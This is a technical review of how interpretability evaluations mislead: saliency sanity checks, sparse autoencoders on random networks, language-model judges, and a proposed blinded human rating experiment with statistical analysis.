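The evidence from these tests consists of similarity measures and the researchers' own inspection, with no outside raters. It led the researchers to warn of "the danger of the visual assessment". They also found that an edge detector, which doesn't use a network, produces maps that look much like some of the saliency maps. People would probably rate such maps as sensible, but this study didn't measure that.

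Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that the test can wrongly count against a method. A random network still passes on information about its input, so its map may highlight the digit. A trained network should also use the digit, so the two maps can agree even if the method works perfectly.

Some tasks were designed so that the right map would look different from the picture's most obvious content. In one, each image contained two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object from a particular group, here the espresso. Guided Backpropagation had failed the original test, but it passed this one because its maps highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random network.

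This reply is a good defence of Guided Backpropagation, though it rests on simple tasks and example images. It is less helpful to the person looking at the map, because when an image has a single object in the middle, as many do, a map that highlights the object looks right whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should use a method that ignores the model, but add that passing a check for this may prove little.

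### SAEs on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) later applied the same idea to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. A language model then wrote an explanation of each sampled feature and used it to judge whether marked words activated the feature.

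For the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider for small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference between trained and random single-layer models. The scores in this study were automatic, with no human raters. A person would probably also have rated many of the random models' features highly, because those features had simple, real patterns.

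The pattern was usually a word. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely a feature's activity was spread over different tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. Entropy is 0 bits if a feature fires on only one token and 3 bits if it fires equally on eight. In trained models, entropy rose from early layers to late ones, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise this way.

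A random network can preserve such patterns because it treats the same word consistently. Suppose the input x is a sum of a few active features z with directions D, plus some noise:

x = Dz + noise

A layer with random weights W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the same few features in z are still active, so an SAE can find them again. Real networks also contain steps that this equation leaves out, and in small experiments the researchers found signs that random networks may even strengthen the sparse structure. Their control supports the general idea, because the scores fell almost to chance when they destroyed the consistency by giving each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

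So "fires on the word 'bridge'" can correctly describe a feature in a network that has learned nothing. The error is taking that label as evidence of a learned concept. This result is less damaging to SAEs than the paper's title might suggest, because features from trained models can still be more abstract even when the average score doesn't reflect it. Any study that reports only the average has a more serious problem.

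Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but randomized parts of the SAE. In the variant with the most striking result, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting point. That variant's mean automated interpretability score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE of the same type.

The "close to random" constraint leaves more room for learning than its name suggests. It required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, and because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction at the limit is a mixture of 0.8 parts random and 0.6 parts learned. This variant could also freely learn when each feature should fire, which determines the examples, and the judge saw only the examples. When the team instead fixed the part of the SAE that determines when features fire, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. This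 suggests that learning when to fire matters for interpretability, although 30% is still a lot for features with random triggers.

Korznikov and colleagues also read the examples for the highest-scoring features and found apparently abstract concepts, such as words for kindness and other good traits in people. They knew that the SAEs were partly random, which if anything should have made them sceptical. But they looked at the best of 200 features, so we can't infer from their reading how often a person would accept a random one.

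### Dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found "active" spots in the salmon's brain because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. With 1,000 tests and a threshold of .05, chance alone produces about 50 positive results.

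*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term for cases where a full analysis of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism still returns an explanation. In its example, a version of BERT with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns of activity correlated "significantly" with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activity predicted this with some success.

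In this case the misleading evidence was statistical and involved no human raters. According to the paper, a standard correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations. The classifier's success is harder to remove by correction, and it probably has the same source as the SAE results. "Wonderful" and "awful" are different inputs and produce different activity in the random network, so a classifier can learn to tell them apart using the sentiment already present in the reviews.

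Searching for features closely resembles multiple testing. A researcher who browses 1,000 features for one related to deception is running an informal test on each. If one has ten top examples that all seem to involve lying, it looks like a discovery, and the other 999 don't appear in the paper. The match feels even more convincing because the researcher had the hypothesis before finding the feature.

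The paper proposes comparing every finding with the same analysis of a randomized network, because an effect can be large compared with chance and still no larger than a random network produces. The right comparison depends on the claim. Heap's team used random networks to test whether a feature needed any training, while Bolukbasi's team used random directions to test whether it is special within a trained model, and a feature could pass either test and fail the other.

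### A doughnut in place of a feather

In all these studies, there was nothing special for the rater to find or the score to detect. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, went further and built networks whose feature visualizations misrepresent what the features respond to.

They started with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts, and added a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for a synthetic one. Three more units combine them, where k is a very large number:

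B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

When the image is natural, the network suppresses the doughnut signal, so the unit responds to feathers. Feature visualization uses a synthetic image, for which the network suppresses the feather signal and passes on the doughnut signal instead. The visualization therefore shows a doughnut, although the unit ignores doughnuts in real photographs.

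In this way, the team could give every unit in the final layer a false picture, such as the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on natural images fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second technique, they made the visualizations of 512 units in another network almost identical without changing its accuracy.

The study shows what a visualization can hide, but it doesn't report how raters interpreted the false pictures, so it leaves open how many people would be misled. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could tell from the picture alone that it was false. Raters would give a clear doughnut a high interpretability rating and agree on the wrong label.

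Somebody has to build such a network deliberately, so Geirhos and colleagues also compared how ordinary networks process visualizations and natural images. They found that the two take largely different paths through the network, and concluded that visualizations don't explain how networks process natural images. That seems a little too strong, because participants in the Tübingen experiments used visualizations to predict responses to photographs with 65% to 82% accuracy. Visualizations do provide some information about responses to natural images, though less than their clarity suggests.

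### Judging one explanation at a time

The experiments so far provide a lot of evidence about misleading material but rather little about the people who look at it. Two studies of other kinds of explanation come closer to showing confirmation bias directly.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested nearly 1,000 people on four methods that explain an image classifier's decisions. Some produce heatmaps, and others match parts of the image to similar parts of training images. In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged how likely the prediction was to be right. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

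A convincing explanation of a wrong prediction can still be a good explanation. If the classifier mistook one sparrow for another because of its striped head, a map that highlights the head is accurate. But participants needed to notice that the prediction was wrong, and an explanation on its own gave them a reason to agree with it.

The second task showed four predictions for the same image, each with its explanation, and asked which was correct. The researchers hid the names of the predicted categories so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew. Participants chose correctly only about 40% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. If they either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew it in only a fifth of the trials:

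0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40

Kim and colleagues designed this comparison to reduce confirmation bias, since a person can't agree with all four. It also showed that the explanations helped little. Participants still valued them enough to want a model that was 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate before giving them up. Most interpretability ratings resemble the first task, because the rater sees one feature and considers one label.

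In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (September 2026) followed people's reasoning more closely. Nine people without training in machine learning looked at an AI system's score for a credit-card application. They saw three explanations of the score, first one at a time and then all together. One listed how much each factor contributed to the score, one gave the smallest changes that would improve it, and one used curves to show how it would change if a single factor changed.

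The curves don't show which factor contributed most to the current score, but all nine participants used them to rank the factors. One reasoned that the on-time payment rate mattered most because its curve was the steepest. When all three explanations were available, participants could have found the correct ranking in the list of contributions, but they often stayed with the explanation they had found most intuitive. One participant ranked the factors from the curves, saw that the list seemed to match, and took this as proof that the curves could be read that way. Another said the list made no sense and relied on the curves alone.

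As in the coffee example, people turn their first reading into a label, count later evidence that fits as confirmation, and disregard evidence that doesn't. But nine interviews are too few to establish how often this happens. The same bias could also have affected how the researchers interpreted participants' remarks and sorted them into themes.

The interview questions may also have contributed. Participants had to answer using only the explanation in front of them, and asking which three factors had the biggest impact suggests that an answer exists. Orne would have called this a demand characteristic, as is an instruction to name the concept that a set of images shares.

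Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that tells people when a question goes beyond what an explanation can support, says why, and offers an explanation that can answer it. In an online study with 316 participants, it significantly improved people's ability to recognize unsupported conclusions. In the interviews, people had often kept their misunderstanding when an earlier chatbot gave them the right explanation without pointing out the error. Raters who have decided that a feature means "references to coffee" may be similar, and twenty more snippets about coffee would probably just make them more certain.

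## Does using language models as raters remove the problem?

A language model has no stake in SAEs, doesn't get tired, and can rate thousands of features, far more than three or four people could. But people still write its instructions, decide which model to use, and choose the human answers used to validate it, so their expectations can affect the result through each of these choices.

### How an automated score works

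*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual procedure. One language model writes an explanation of a feature, a prediction test measures how good the explanation is, and the researchers combine the results into a score for the whole SAE. OpenAI introduced this approach in 2023, using GPT-4 to predict how strongly a neuron would fire on each word. Delphi, a later system from the research group EleutherAI, can use a simpler test, in which the model predicts only whether a text activates the feature. This simpler test and the use of open models made scoring about 150 times cheaper.

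*C2R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) gives a complete example. One model, the explainer, saw 15 texts in which a feature fired on words such as "round" and "circular", and described it as firing on words for round shapes. A second model, the judge, got only this description and 15 new texts, and had to list the ones that would activate the feature. Nine of the new texts are easy because they contain no word for roundness. A text about the "eleventh round" of a racing series is harder, because "round" doesn't refer to a shape there. The feature's score is the share of predictions that match the network's recorded activations.

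The test has an answer key, so a judge can't raise the score merely by favoring an explanation. A language model judge gets the same instructions for every feature and keeps no memory of earlier ones, and another team can repeat the whole procedure. Human raters can take the same test with the same instructions, but they remember the features they have already seen, and another team would probably have to recruit different people.

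### What people still decide

The explainer's prompt includes the instruction to "summarize in a single sentence what the neuron is activating on". Like the instruction to name a concept shared by four images, this presupposes that there is one thing to find. Jin and colleagues gave their human annotators almost the same instructions, so comparing people with the model can't reveal any bias that the wording causes in both. The prompt also mentions capitalization and punctuation, which raters might otherwise overlook, but a prompt can only correct for oversights that its writer has thought of.

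How the test items are built also matters. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined a popular test called fuzzing, in which the judge sees a text with some words marked and says whether those words fit the explanation. Chen used stored results from Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features. In texts that activate a feature, Neuronpedia's software marks the strongly activating words. In the other texts, it marks random words, but sets the number of marks using a count that also includes weakly activating words. For a set of GPT-2 features, the non-activating texts had 3.6 marks on average and the activating texts had 1.9.

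A simple rule that counted the marks was more accurate than the language models. When Chen supplied the number of marks in the non-activating texts, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 (guessing would give 0.5) without using the explanation. The language models, which were given the explanation, reached 0.838. Even a rule that inferred the number of marks in the non-activating texts from the marks themselves scored 0.902 on 500 new features, against 0.844 for the language models.

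The judges don't seem to have exploited the count, and Chen doesn't show that any published ranking of SAEs is wrong. The explanations do contain information. In a test without these cues, one model's predictions correlated with the features' activity at 0.33 on average when it read the real explanations, and at 0.01 when it read shuffled ones. Still, an accuracy of 0.84 is much less impressive because counting marks gets 0.97.

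Chen also summarizes a 2026 study by van der Ben and colleagues, in which the scoring procedure's settings changed scores more than the SAE's design did. A team that tries several settings and keeps the one that favors its new SAE could therefore bias the result even with no human raters.

### Who checks the judge?

Researchers often defend an automated score with a small human study. Jin and colleagues recruited annotators at a university, while *From Input to Output* relied on researchers who knew SAEs. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) did the task themselves. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) compared two language models with each other and used no human raters.

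| Study | Human raters | What they did | Agreement with the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Three people recruited at a university | Predicted which texts activate a feature | 97.3% of predictions, correlation of 0.74 between scores |
| *From Input to Output* | Two researchers with SAE experience | Rated how plausible an explanation is | 95.0% and 92.5% of pass decisions, rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 |
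| Paulo and Belrose | The authors | Found the text that doesn't activate a feature | Rank correlation of 0.85 |
| Mendoza-Smith | None | | |

### 97.3% agreement and a correlation of 0.74

The two figures from Jin and colleagues are compatible because they measure different things. The match rate compares individual predictions, many of which are easy. The correlation measures whether people and the judge give high scores to the same features, and the features' scores hardly differ. Scores averaged about 0.92, or nearly 14 correct predictions out of 15, and a single disagreement changes a feature's score by 0.067.

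A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If people and the judge disagree on 2.7% of predictions at random, the difference between their scores for a feature has a variance of about 0.027/15 = 0.0018. If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 0.06, slightly less than one prediction, the correlation is about

1 − 0.0018 / (2 × 0.06²) = 0.75

With a standard deviation of 0.2, the same disagreements would give a correlation of 0.98. The actual standard deviation isn't in the paper, but 0.06 is plausible when nearly all the scores are high.

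The judge can therefore be a good substitute for people on a typical text but a mediocre one for ranking features. The correlation of 0.74 is also uncertain. It ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 among the three annotators, and with only 30 features, its 95% interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.87.

The scores of the two SAEs were even closer. Jin and colleagues added a training penalty that discourages an SAE from splitting one concept among several features. Their SAE scored 0.924 and the standard one 0.921. With 128 features and 15 predictions each, that gap is about six predictions out of 1,920, while people and the judge would disagree on about 52. The team reasonably claims only that its penalty doesn't harm interpretability. A human study of this size couldn't have confirmed an improvement of 0.003.

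### Plausible to two experts

The kappa of 0.826 mentioned earlier for *From Input to Output* measures how well the two researchers agreed with each other. They agreed with the judge about as well, without having seen its scores.

However, both the researchers and the judge were assessing plausibility. The system under test describes what activates a feature, what the feature makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. One feature activates on "alone" and promotes words such as "horrible" and "cruel", which the system explains by saying that isolation evokes negative feelings. Another activates on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". The rubric gives higher scores for a clear connection in meaning, so the second feature scores badly even though both halves of its description passed their own tests. There may be no real connection,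 or the network may have learned one that seems odd to people. A judge that shares human ideas of what makes sense will agree with human raters in either case.

The system also revises its explanations for up to ten rounds, using the judge's scores as feedback. The share that passed all the tests rose from 8% to 80%. Some of the improvement is certainly real, because one test runs the network on new sentences to see whether the feature fires. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which wrote the explanations, also judged the connection between the two halves, and language models may favour their own writing.

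The team therefore had GPT-5.6-Sol rescore the explanations. It agreed with DeepSeek on 80.4% of pass decisions about the connection, with a rank correlation of 0.65, so DeepSeek agreed more closely with the two researchers than with GPT-5.6-Sol. The choice of features may explain part of this difference. The researchers' 40 features were chosen to cover low, middle and high scores, while the average score across all 250 features was 4.0. That is the pass mark, where a one-point disagreement can easily change the decision. Using a second judge can reveal a preference for DeepSeek's style, but not a preference for fluent, confident text if both models share it, and the human raters may have had that preference too.

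### Features F01 to F75

Mendoza-Smith tested SAEs that save storage by describing each feature's direction with 7 or 200 numbers instead of 512. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o saw 15 top-activating texts for each of 75 features, 25 from each of three SAEs, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the texts fitted a single theme. The features had only anonymous labels, F01 to F75.

It would be hard to keep human experts this blind, because they might remember the last ten features, recognize a colleague's work or discuss the results with each other. The coherence ratings averaged 3.59 for the standard SAE, 3.72 for the 200-number version and 2.83 for the 7-number version. Mendoza-Smith reports the clear drop for the most compressed design, although an inventor would hope for a different result.

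The ratings are imprecise even with blinding. The 95% interval for the difference between the 200-number version and the standard SAE runs from about −0.4 to 0.7 points, so either could be noticeably better. Each judge rated every feature three times, but at a setting that makes a model's answers nearly identical, so the repeats add little information.

The two judges' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74. This shows that they responded to similar things in the texts, but the study provides no evidence that people would agree with them. Both judges were also given only top examples, and would presumably have rated highly the song titles that misled human annotators of BERT.

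### Finding the intruder

Paulo and Belrose left out the written explanation because the prompt used to generate it can change the score. Their task showed five short texts, four of which activated the same feature, and asked which was the intruder. Paulo and Belrose averaged 65% on 56 features from a small language model, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% when the texts came from the strongest tenth of activations.

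Using authors as raters matters less here than it would for clarity ratings, because the task has a right answer. But the authors could have tried harder than outsiders, and they could remember earlier questions about the same feature, while the language model answered each question without seeing the earlier ones. Paulo and Belrose mixed the features to limit this advantage, but it may be one reason people mostly scored higher than Claude Sonnet 3.5. In Chouman's study, where raters marked quality, a Claude model gave higher marks than people did.

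The choice of judge made a large difference. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged only 27%, so a team that relied on it might have concluded that most of these features were close to meaningless. The scores from four larger models had correlations of 0.77 to 0.84 with the human scores and 0.85 to 0.91 with one another. The models could agree more with one another because they make the same mistakes. But the human scores were also noisier, since they were based on 10 to 20 questions per feature rather than the models' 100, and that could account for the whole difference.

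Human accuracy correlated less strongly with scores based on written explanations (0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection, the test of whether a text activates the feature at all) than with a language model's results on the intruder task (0.84). This is some evidence against the usual procedure, but the comparison favours the intruder task because human accuracy was measured on that task.

### Imitating people who look at images

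For image models, researchers have tried to replace the participants in prediction tasks. The 2023 study in which crowdworkers chose between two photographs cost about $12,000. Zimmermann and colleagues released the crowdworkers' answers so that others could learn to predict which units people find interpretable. They tried two predictors themselves, how concentrated a unit's activity was within an image and how rarely the unit fired, but neither was meaningfully related to people's accuracy.

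Klindt and colleagues used the answers to test an artificial participant. It compares each new photograph with the nine most activating ones, using a standard measure of visual similarity, and gives it the score

score = highest similarity to any of the nine

It then picks the photograph with the higher score. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with people peaked at 0.71 in the early layers of one network and was lower in later layers. The drop is unsurprising if later layers respond more to meaning than to appearance. A violin and a trumpet look different, but a person can see that both are instruments.

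Klindt and colleagues call their measure a good first proxy and sensibly use it only for an early layer. But they apply it to a network trained on a different set of much smaller images, for which the 2023 study has no human answers. Using it there assumes that the support from the 2023 human data carries over.

In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel introduced a later score that correlates well with existing human measurements. An earlier version, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, adds that the team tested the score's predictions in a new experiment with people, which is a stronger check than fitting old answers. The paper opens with the line "whatever we can measure at scale, we can optimize", which is also a reason for caution. If somebody trains a network to raise this score, the score may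 no longer agree with people as it does on ordinary networks, much as SoLU made top examples look cleaner without necessarily making neurons simpler. The team would need to test people again on the optimized network.

### Concepts that people labelled in advance

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, avoid new human studies by using labels that already exist. One of their datasets has 312 labelled attributes of birds, such as a striped belly. They check whether an SAE feature fires on the images with a given label, and measure the match with F1, which penalizes both missed images and false alarms:

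F1 = 2 × correct firings / (all firings + all labelled images)

Suppose 100 images show a striped belly and a feature fires on 80 images, 60 of which show one. The feature's F1 is 120/180, or 0.67. Because an SAE may split a concept across features, the method can combine up to three of them. If another feature fires on 30 different images, 25 of which show a striped belly, the pair's F1 is 170/210, or 0.81.

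A large SAE will match some labels by luck, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE. They also edit images to change one attribute, such as a bird's plain breast to a spotted one, and check whether the matching features switch on or off. Untrained SAEs scored almost zero on this second test. In some of the studies already described, the usual automated explanation scores had not clearly separated untrained SAEs from trained ones. For one type of SAE, larger versions matched the bird labels better but responded worse to the edits, so some of the better matches were probably coincidences.

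This method nearly removes expectancy from the human judgments, because the annotators labelled the birds years before anyone trained these SAEs and can't have hoped for one to win. But Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the results can only be as good as the labels. A feature that responds clearly to motion blur would get no credit, because motion blur isn't an attribute of a bird.

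## How can a study keep raters' expectations from deciding the result?

Existing labels can't cover every concept, so researchers will still need people to judge many features. A good study of these judgments would measure the effect of the raters' expectations as well as the clarity of the features. The experiment proposed here would do this for a new SAE and a standard one. Nobody appears to have run it, and the numbers of people and features are only suggestions.

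### The same features under different labels

The researchers draw 45 random features from each SAE and show raters 20 text snippets for each, taken from the feature's whole range of activation strengths. They recruit 21 experts, who have trained SAEs but had no part in developing these two, and 21 people who have never studied neural networks. Each rater writes a short description of a feature and then scores its clarity from 1 to 5.

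The researchers divide the 90 features into three sets of 30, with 15 from each SAE in every set. A rater sees one set labeled "new SAE", another labeled "standard SAE" and the third with no label, so half of the labels are false. The labeling of the sets rotates between groups of raters, so every feature appears equally often with each label and without one. No rater sees the same feature twice.

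Both groups first read the same description of the two SAEs, including what the new one is supposed to improve. Otherwise the label "new SAE" might mean something only to the experts. Raters see the unlabeled features first, because false labels could give them wrong ideas about what each SAE's features look like. Tiredness may then affect the comparison between labeled and unlabeled features, but not the comparison between the two labels, because those appear in random order.

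Suppose the average scores come out as follows.

| Real origin | Labeled "new" | Labeled "standard" | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| New SAE | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Standard SAE | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

Raters score the same features 0.3 points higher when they think the features come from the new SAE. This label effect is larger than the real difference between the SAEs, which is 0.1. A study that showed everyone the true labels would have compared 3.6 with 3.2 and reported a lead of 0.4, most of it due to the labels. The last column suggests that the "new" label raised scores by 0.2 and the "standard" label lowered them by 0.1.

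A label effect of zero could also mean that raters ignored the labels. The researchers should therefore ask raters beforehand which SAE they expect to be clearer, and afterwards which labels they remember.

### Decoys

Each rater also sees 30 decoys, mixed in with the real features and labeled the same way. Half are shuffled decoys, which the researchers make by taking a snippet from each of 20 different features and keeping the original shading. The result looks like an ordinary feature, but the shaded words have nothing in common except by chance. A score of 4 or 5 for a shuffled decoy counts as a false alarm.

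Shuffled decoys can help explain why experts and non-experts give different scores. Suppose experts give at least a 4 to 60% of real features and 5% of shuffled decoys, while non-experts do so for 75% and 30%. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgments, converts each percentage into a position on a bell curve and subtracts:

d′ = z(real features) − z(shuffled decoys)

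This gives a d′ of 1.90 for the experts and 1.20 for the non-experts. If the non-experts had only been more lenient, their d′ would also be 1.90, and they would have accepted only about 11% of the decoys. In this example they are both more lenient and worse at telling real patterns from accidental ones. Chouman and colleagues could not separate these two explanations when their experts gave lower scores than beginners.

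The other 15 decoys are features from an SAE trained on a network with random weights. Such a feature may fire reliably on a single word, so a high score for it may be correct. Korznikov and colleagues found that even SAEs with random parts can get automated scores close to those of ordinary SAEs. These decoys therefore test whether a clarity rating depends on what the network has learned. If real features average 3.4 and random-network features average 3.2, the 3.4 is weak evidence that the SAE has found learned concepts.

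*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests other controls, such as randomizing only one block of the network or using a partly trained version. For example, a researcher who says that a concept emerges late in training should compare the trained network's features with those from earlier in training.

### Why raters matter as much as features

An analyst could fit this model to the scores for the labeled real features:

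score = m + aL + bN + cE + dLE + (u + vL) + (w + xL + yLE) + noise

L is 1 if the label is "new" and 0 if it is "standard". N is 1 if the feature really comes from the new SAE, and E is 1 if the rater is an expert. The label effect is a for non-experts and a + d for experts, so d is the difference expertise makes. b is the real difference between the SAEs, and c is how much more lenient or strict experts generally are.

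The terms in brackets are random effects, which account for these raters and features being samples from larger populations. Each rater has their own leniency, u, and departure from the average label effect, v. Each feature has its own clarity, w, and sensitivity to labels, x, which may differ between experts and non-experts by y. This extends the simple model of a rating from the beginning of the report by letting the shift vary between people.

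Some analyses include only u and w. For example, *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) uses a separate starting level for each annotator and each dialogue. This accounts for generous raters, but a test of labels also needs v. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, gives a rule for choosing these terms. Each rater sees both labels but belongs to only one group, so the rater part of the model needs a term for the label alone. Both groups score each feature under both labels, so the feature part needs a term for the combination of group and label.

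Leaving out v can make a result look far more certain than it is. The uncertainty in the average label effect is roughly

(standard error)² = variance of v / number of raters + variance of x / number of features + noise

More features reduce the second and third terms but not the first. If the label effect varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.3, five raters leave a standard error of at least

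0.3 / √5 ≈ 0.13

however many features they score. The table shows what happens when a single rating also has noise of one point. It assumes that all features are equally sensitive to labels and that differences in their clarity cancel out.

| Raters | 30 features per label | 300 features per label | Unlimited features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 21 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 42 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

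Going from 5 to 42 raters helps much more than giving five raters ten times as many features. The 0.3 figure is a guess, and the true variation could be larger. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, EnergyDPS's lead over MACO ranged from 0.13 to 2.55 points among only four people.

With 42 raters, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an average label effect of about 0.17 points. Testing whether expertise changes that effect means comparing two groups of 21, so the groups' label effects would have to differ by about 0.34 points to give the same chance of detection. That difference is larger than the label effect in the example. Detecting a difference of 0.2 points would take about 60 people per group.

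Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, show the same problem with real ratings. They simulated comparisons between two AI models by resampling ratings from 123 people who each judged the safety of 350 conversations. The p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they resampled raters separately for every conversation, as though each conversation had its own set of raters, and 0.045 when they kept the same raters across conversations.

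In another dataset, the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. Taking the batches into account raised the number of ratings needed to detect a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. Pandita and colleagues note that evaluations often collect only three to five ratings per item and don't record which rater gave which score, so nobody can do this analysis afterwards.

### Could the raters tell anyway?

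Leaving off the labels doesn't guarantee that raters are blind. After scoring the unlabeled features, they should therefore guess which SAE each one came from or answer "don't know". Bang's blinding index, a measure from clinical trials, is

index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all responses

An expert with 20 right guesses, 6 wrong ones and 4 "don't know" answers has a blinding index of (20 − 6)/30, or 0.47. The index is 1 if every guess is right and about 0 if the rater guesses at random. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) lists 0.2 and 0.3 as cutoffs for successful blinding but calls them ad hoc. With only 30 guesses, the 95% interval for this expert runs from about 0.18 to 0.75, so one person's index isn't very informative.

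The experiment's label effect gives a better idea of how much an index of 0.47 matters. If the label effect is 0.3 points and a private guess influences a rater as much as a printed label does, raters with this index would give the new SAE an undeserved lead of about 0.47 × 0.3 = 0.14 points, which could account for the entire 0.1-point lead among the unlabeled features in the example.

Researchers should calculate the index separately for each SAE, since a rater who always answers "new" would score 1 for the new SAE and −1 for the standard one. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* describes an acupuncture trial in which 33 of 44 patients given the real treatment and 36 of 45 given a sham thought their treatment was real. The patients evidently couldn't tell the treatments apart, but the two indices, 0.5 and −0.6, look like failures of blinding. Their sum, −0.1, gives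 a better picture.

Even experts can't always tell new violins from old ones. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues include data from a study in which renowned soloists tried to do this. They guessed right 33 times and wrong 31 times, and answered "don't know" 5 times.

A more serious limit of the index is that raters may identify a better method from its quality alone. If the new SAE's features are clearer, a rater who guesses "new" for every clear feature will often be right without recognizing anything else about them. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, points out that guesses in trials can't separate failed blinding from hunches about which treatment works. She prefers to have assessors report when something has revealed the treatment. A rater could similarly tick a box marked "I recognized this feature or its SAE".

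In clinical trials, it can help to ask patients early which treatment they think they received, before it has had much effect. *Successful Blinding or Wishful Thinking?*, an analysis of a manual therapy trial, used guesses collected after the first, sixth and twelfth sessions. But raters can see immediately how clear a feature is, and asking them to guess the method before they score the feature would make them think about the method.

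Shuffled examples could avoid this problem. In a short final round, the researchers could show raters decoys, each mixing examples from different features of a single SAE, and ask only which SAE each decoy came from. The examples in a decoy have no common meaning, so raters who guess correctly more often than chance must be using another cue, such as the amount of pale shading. The researchers could then change the display to hide that cue.

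### Blinding the analysts

After collecting ratings, researchers must still decide whether to drop a careless rater or how to treat missing scores, and seeing the results first can influence these decisions. In a 2015 essay, the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for wider use of blind analysis, in which researchers make such choices before they can see the true results. A computer can hide the results by adding noise or a systematic bias, or by scrambling the labels (Stanford News, 2015). Researchers in some areas of particle physics and cosmology already consider blind analysis essential.

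Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen (2025), in *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration*, recommend splitting the work between two people. A data manager alters the data to remove the effect of interest, and an analyst writes the full analysis using the altered data. The analyst gets the real data only after registering the final analysis. In their own psychology replications, Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen shuffled the outcomes and left everything else intact.

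For a rating study, it would be better to leave the scores unchanged and scramble the SAE names separately for each feature. The analyst could still see that one rater took seven seconds per item, gave high scores to shuffled decoys or disagreed with everyone else, but not whether removing that rater would help the new SAE. *PriorProof* dropped a rater after computing the results. Making the same decision with the names scrambled would have left less room for suspicion.

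*Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* (2023) provides the best evidence on blind analysis. In the study, 120 teams answered the same questions with the same data. Fifty-nine teams used blind analysis, and 61 preregistered, committing to a written plan in advance. The blinded teams departed from their plans less often. The data were about 71 times as likely if blinding reduces deviations as under the competing hypothesis (a Bayes factor of 71). The two methods took about the same time, which the researchers had not expected. The study doesn't show that the blinded teams' answers were more accurate.

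### Decisions before the first rating

Preregistration is still useful for decisions that don't depend on unexpected problems in the data, such as the number of raters, the main comparison and the exclusion rules. In psychology, preregistered studies tend to have larger samples, but they don't consistently report fewer positive results. Because these researchers often depart from their plans without saying so, a plan helps most if readers compare it with the published paper.

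Independent raters are also easier to keep blind. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* (Kahan, Rehal and Cro, 2015) reviewed 125 trials in which at least some of the people involved knew which treatment each patient received. Assessors were blind in 71% of the trials that used independent assessors (15 of 21), 24% of those in which the patients' doctors or carers assessed the outcome, and 5% of those in which the patients did. This doesn't show that independent assessors are more accurate, but a person who didn't help develop an SAE has had less chance to learn what its features look like.

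The researchers should finalize the rubric before anyone sees the scores, since they could otherwise redefine "clear" to suit the new SAE. Nobody seems to have tested how much setting the rubric early improves interpretability ratings, and doing so won't correct a rubric that was biased from the start, such as one that favors natural-looking pictures. Someone with no stake in either method should write the rubric, or at least check it.

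### Costs, and the case for looking freely

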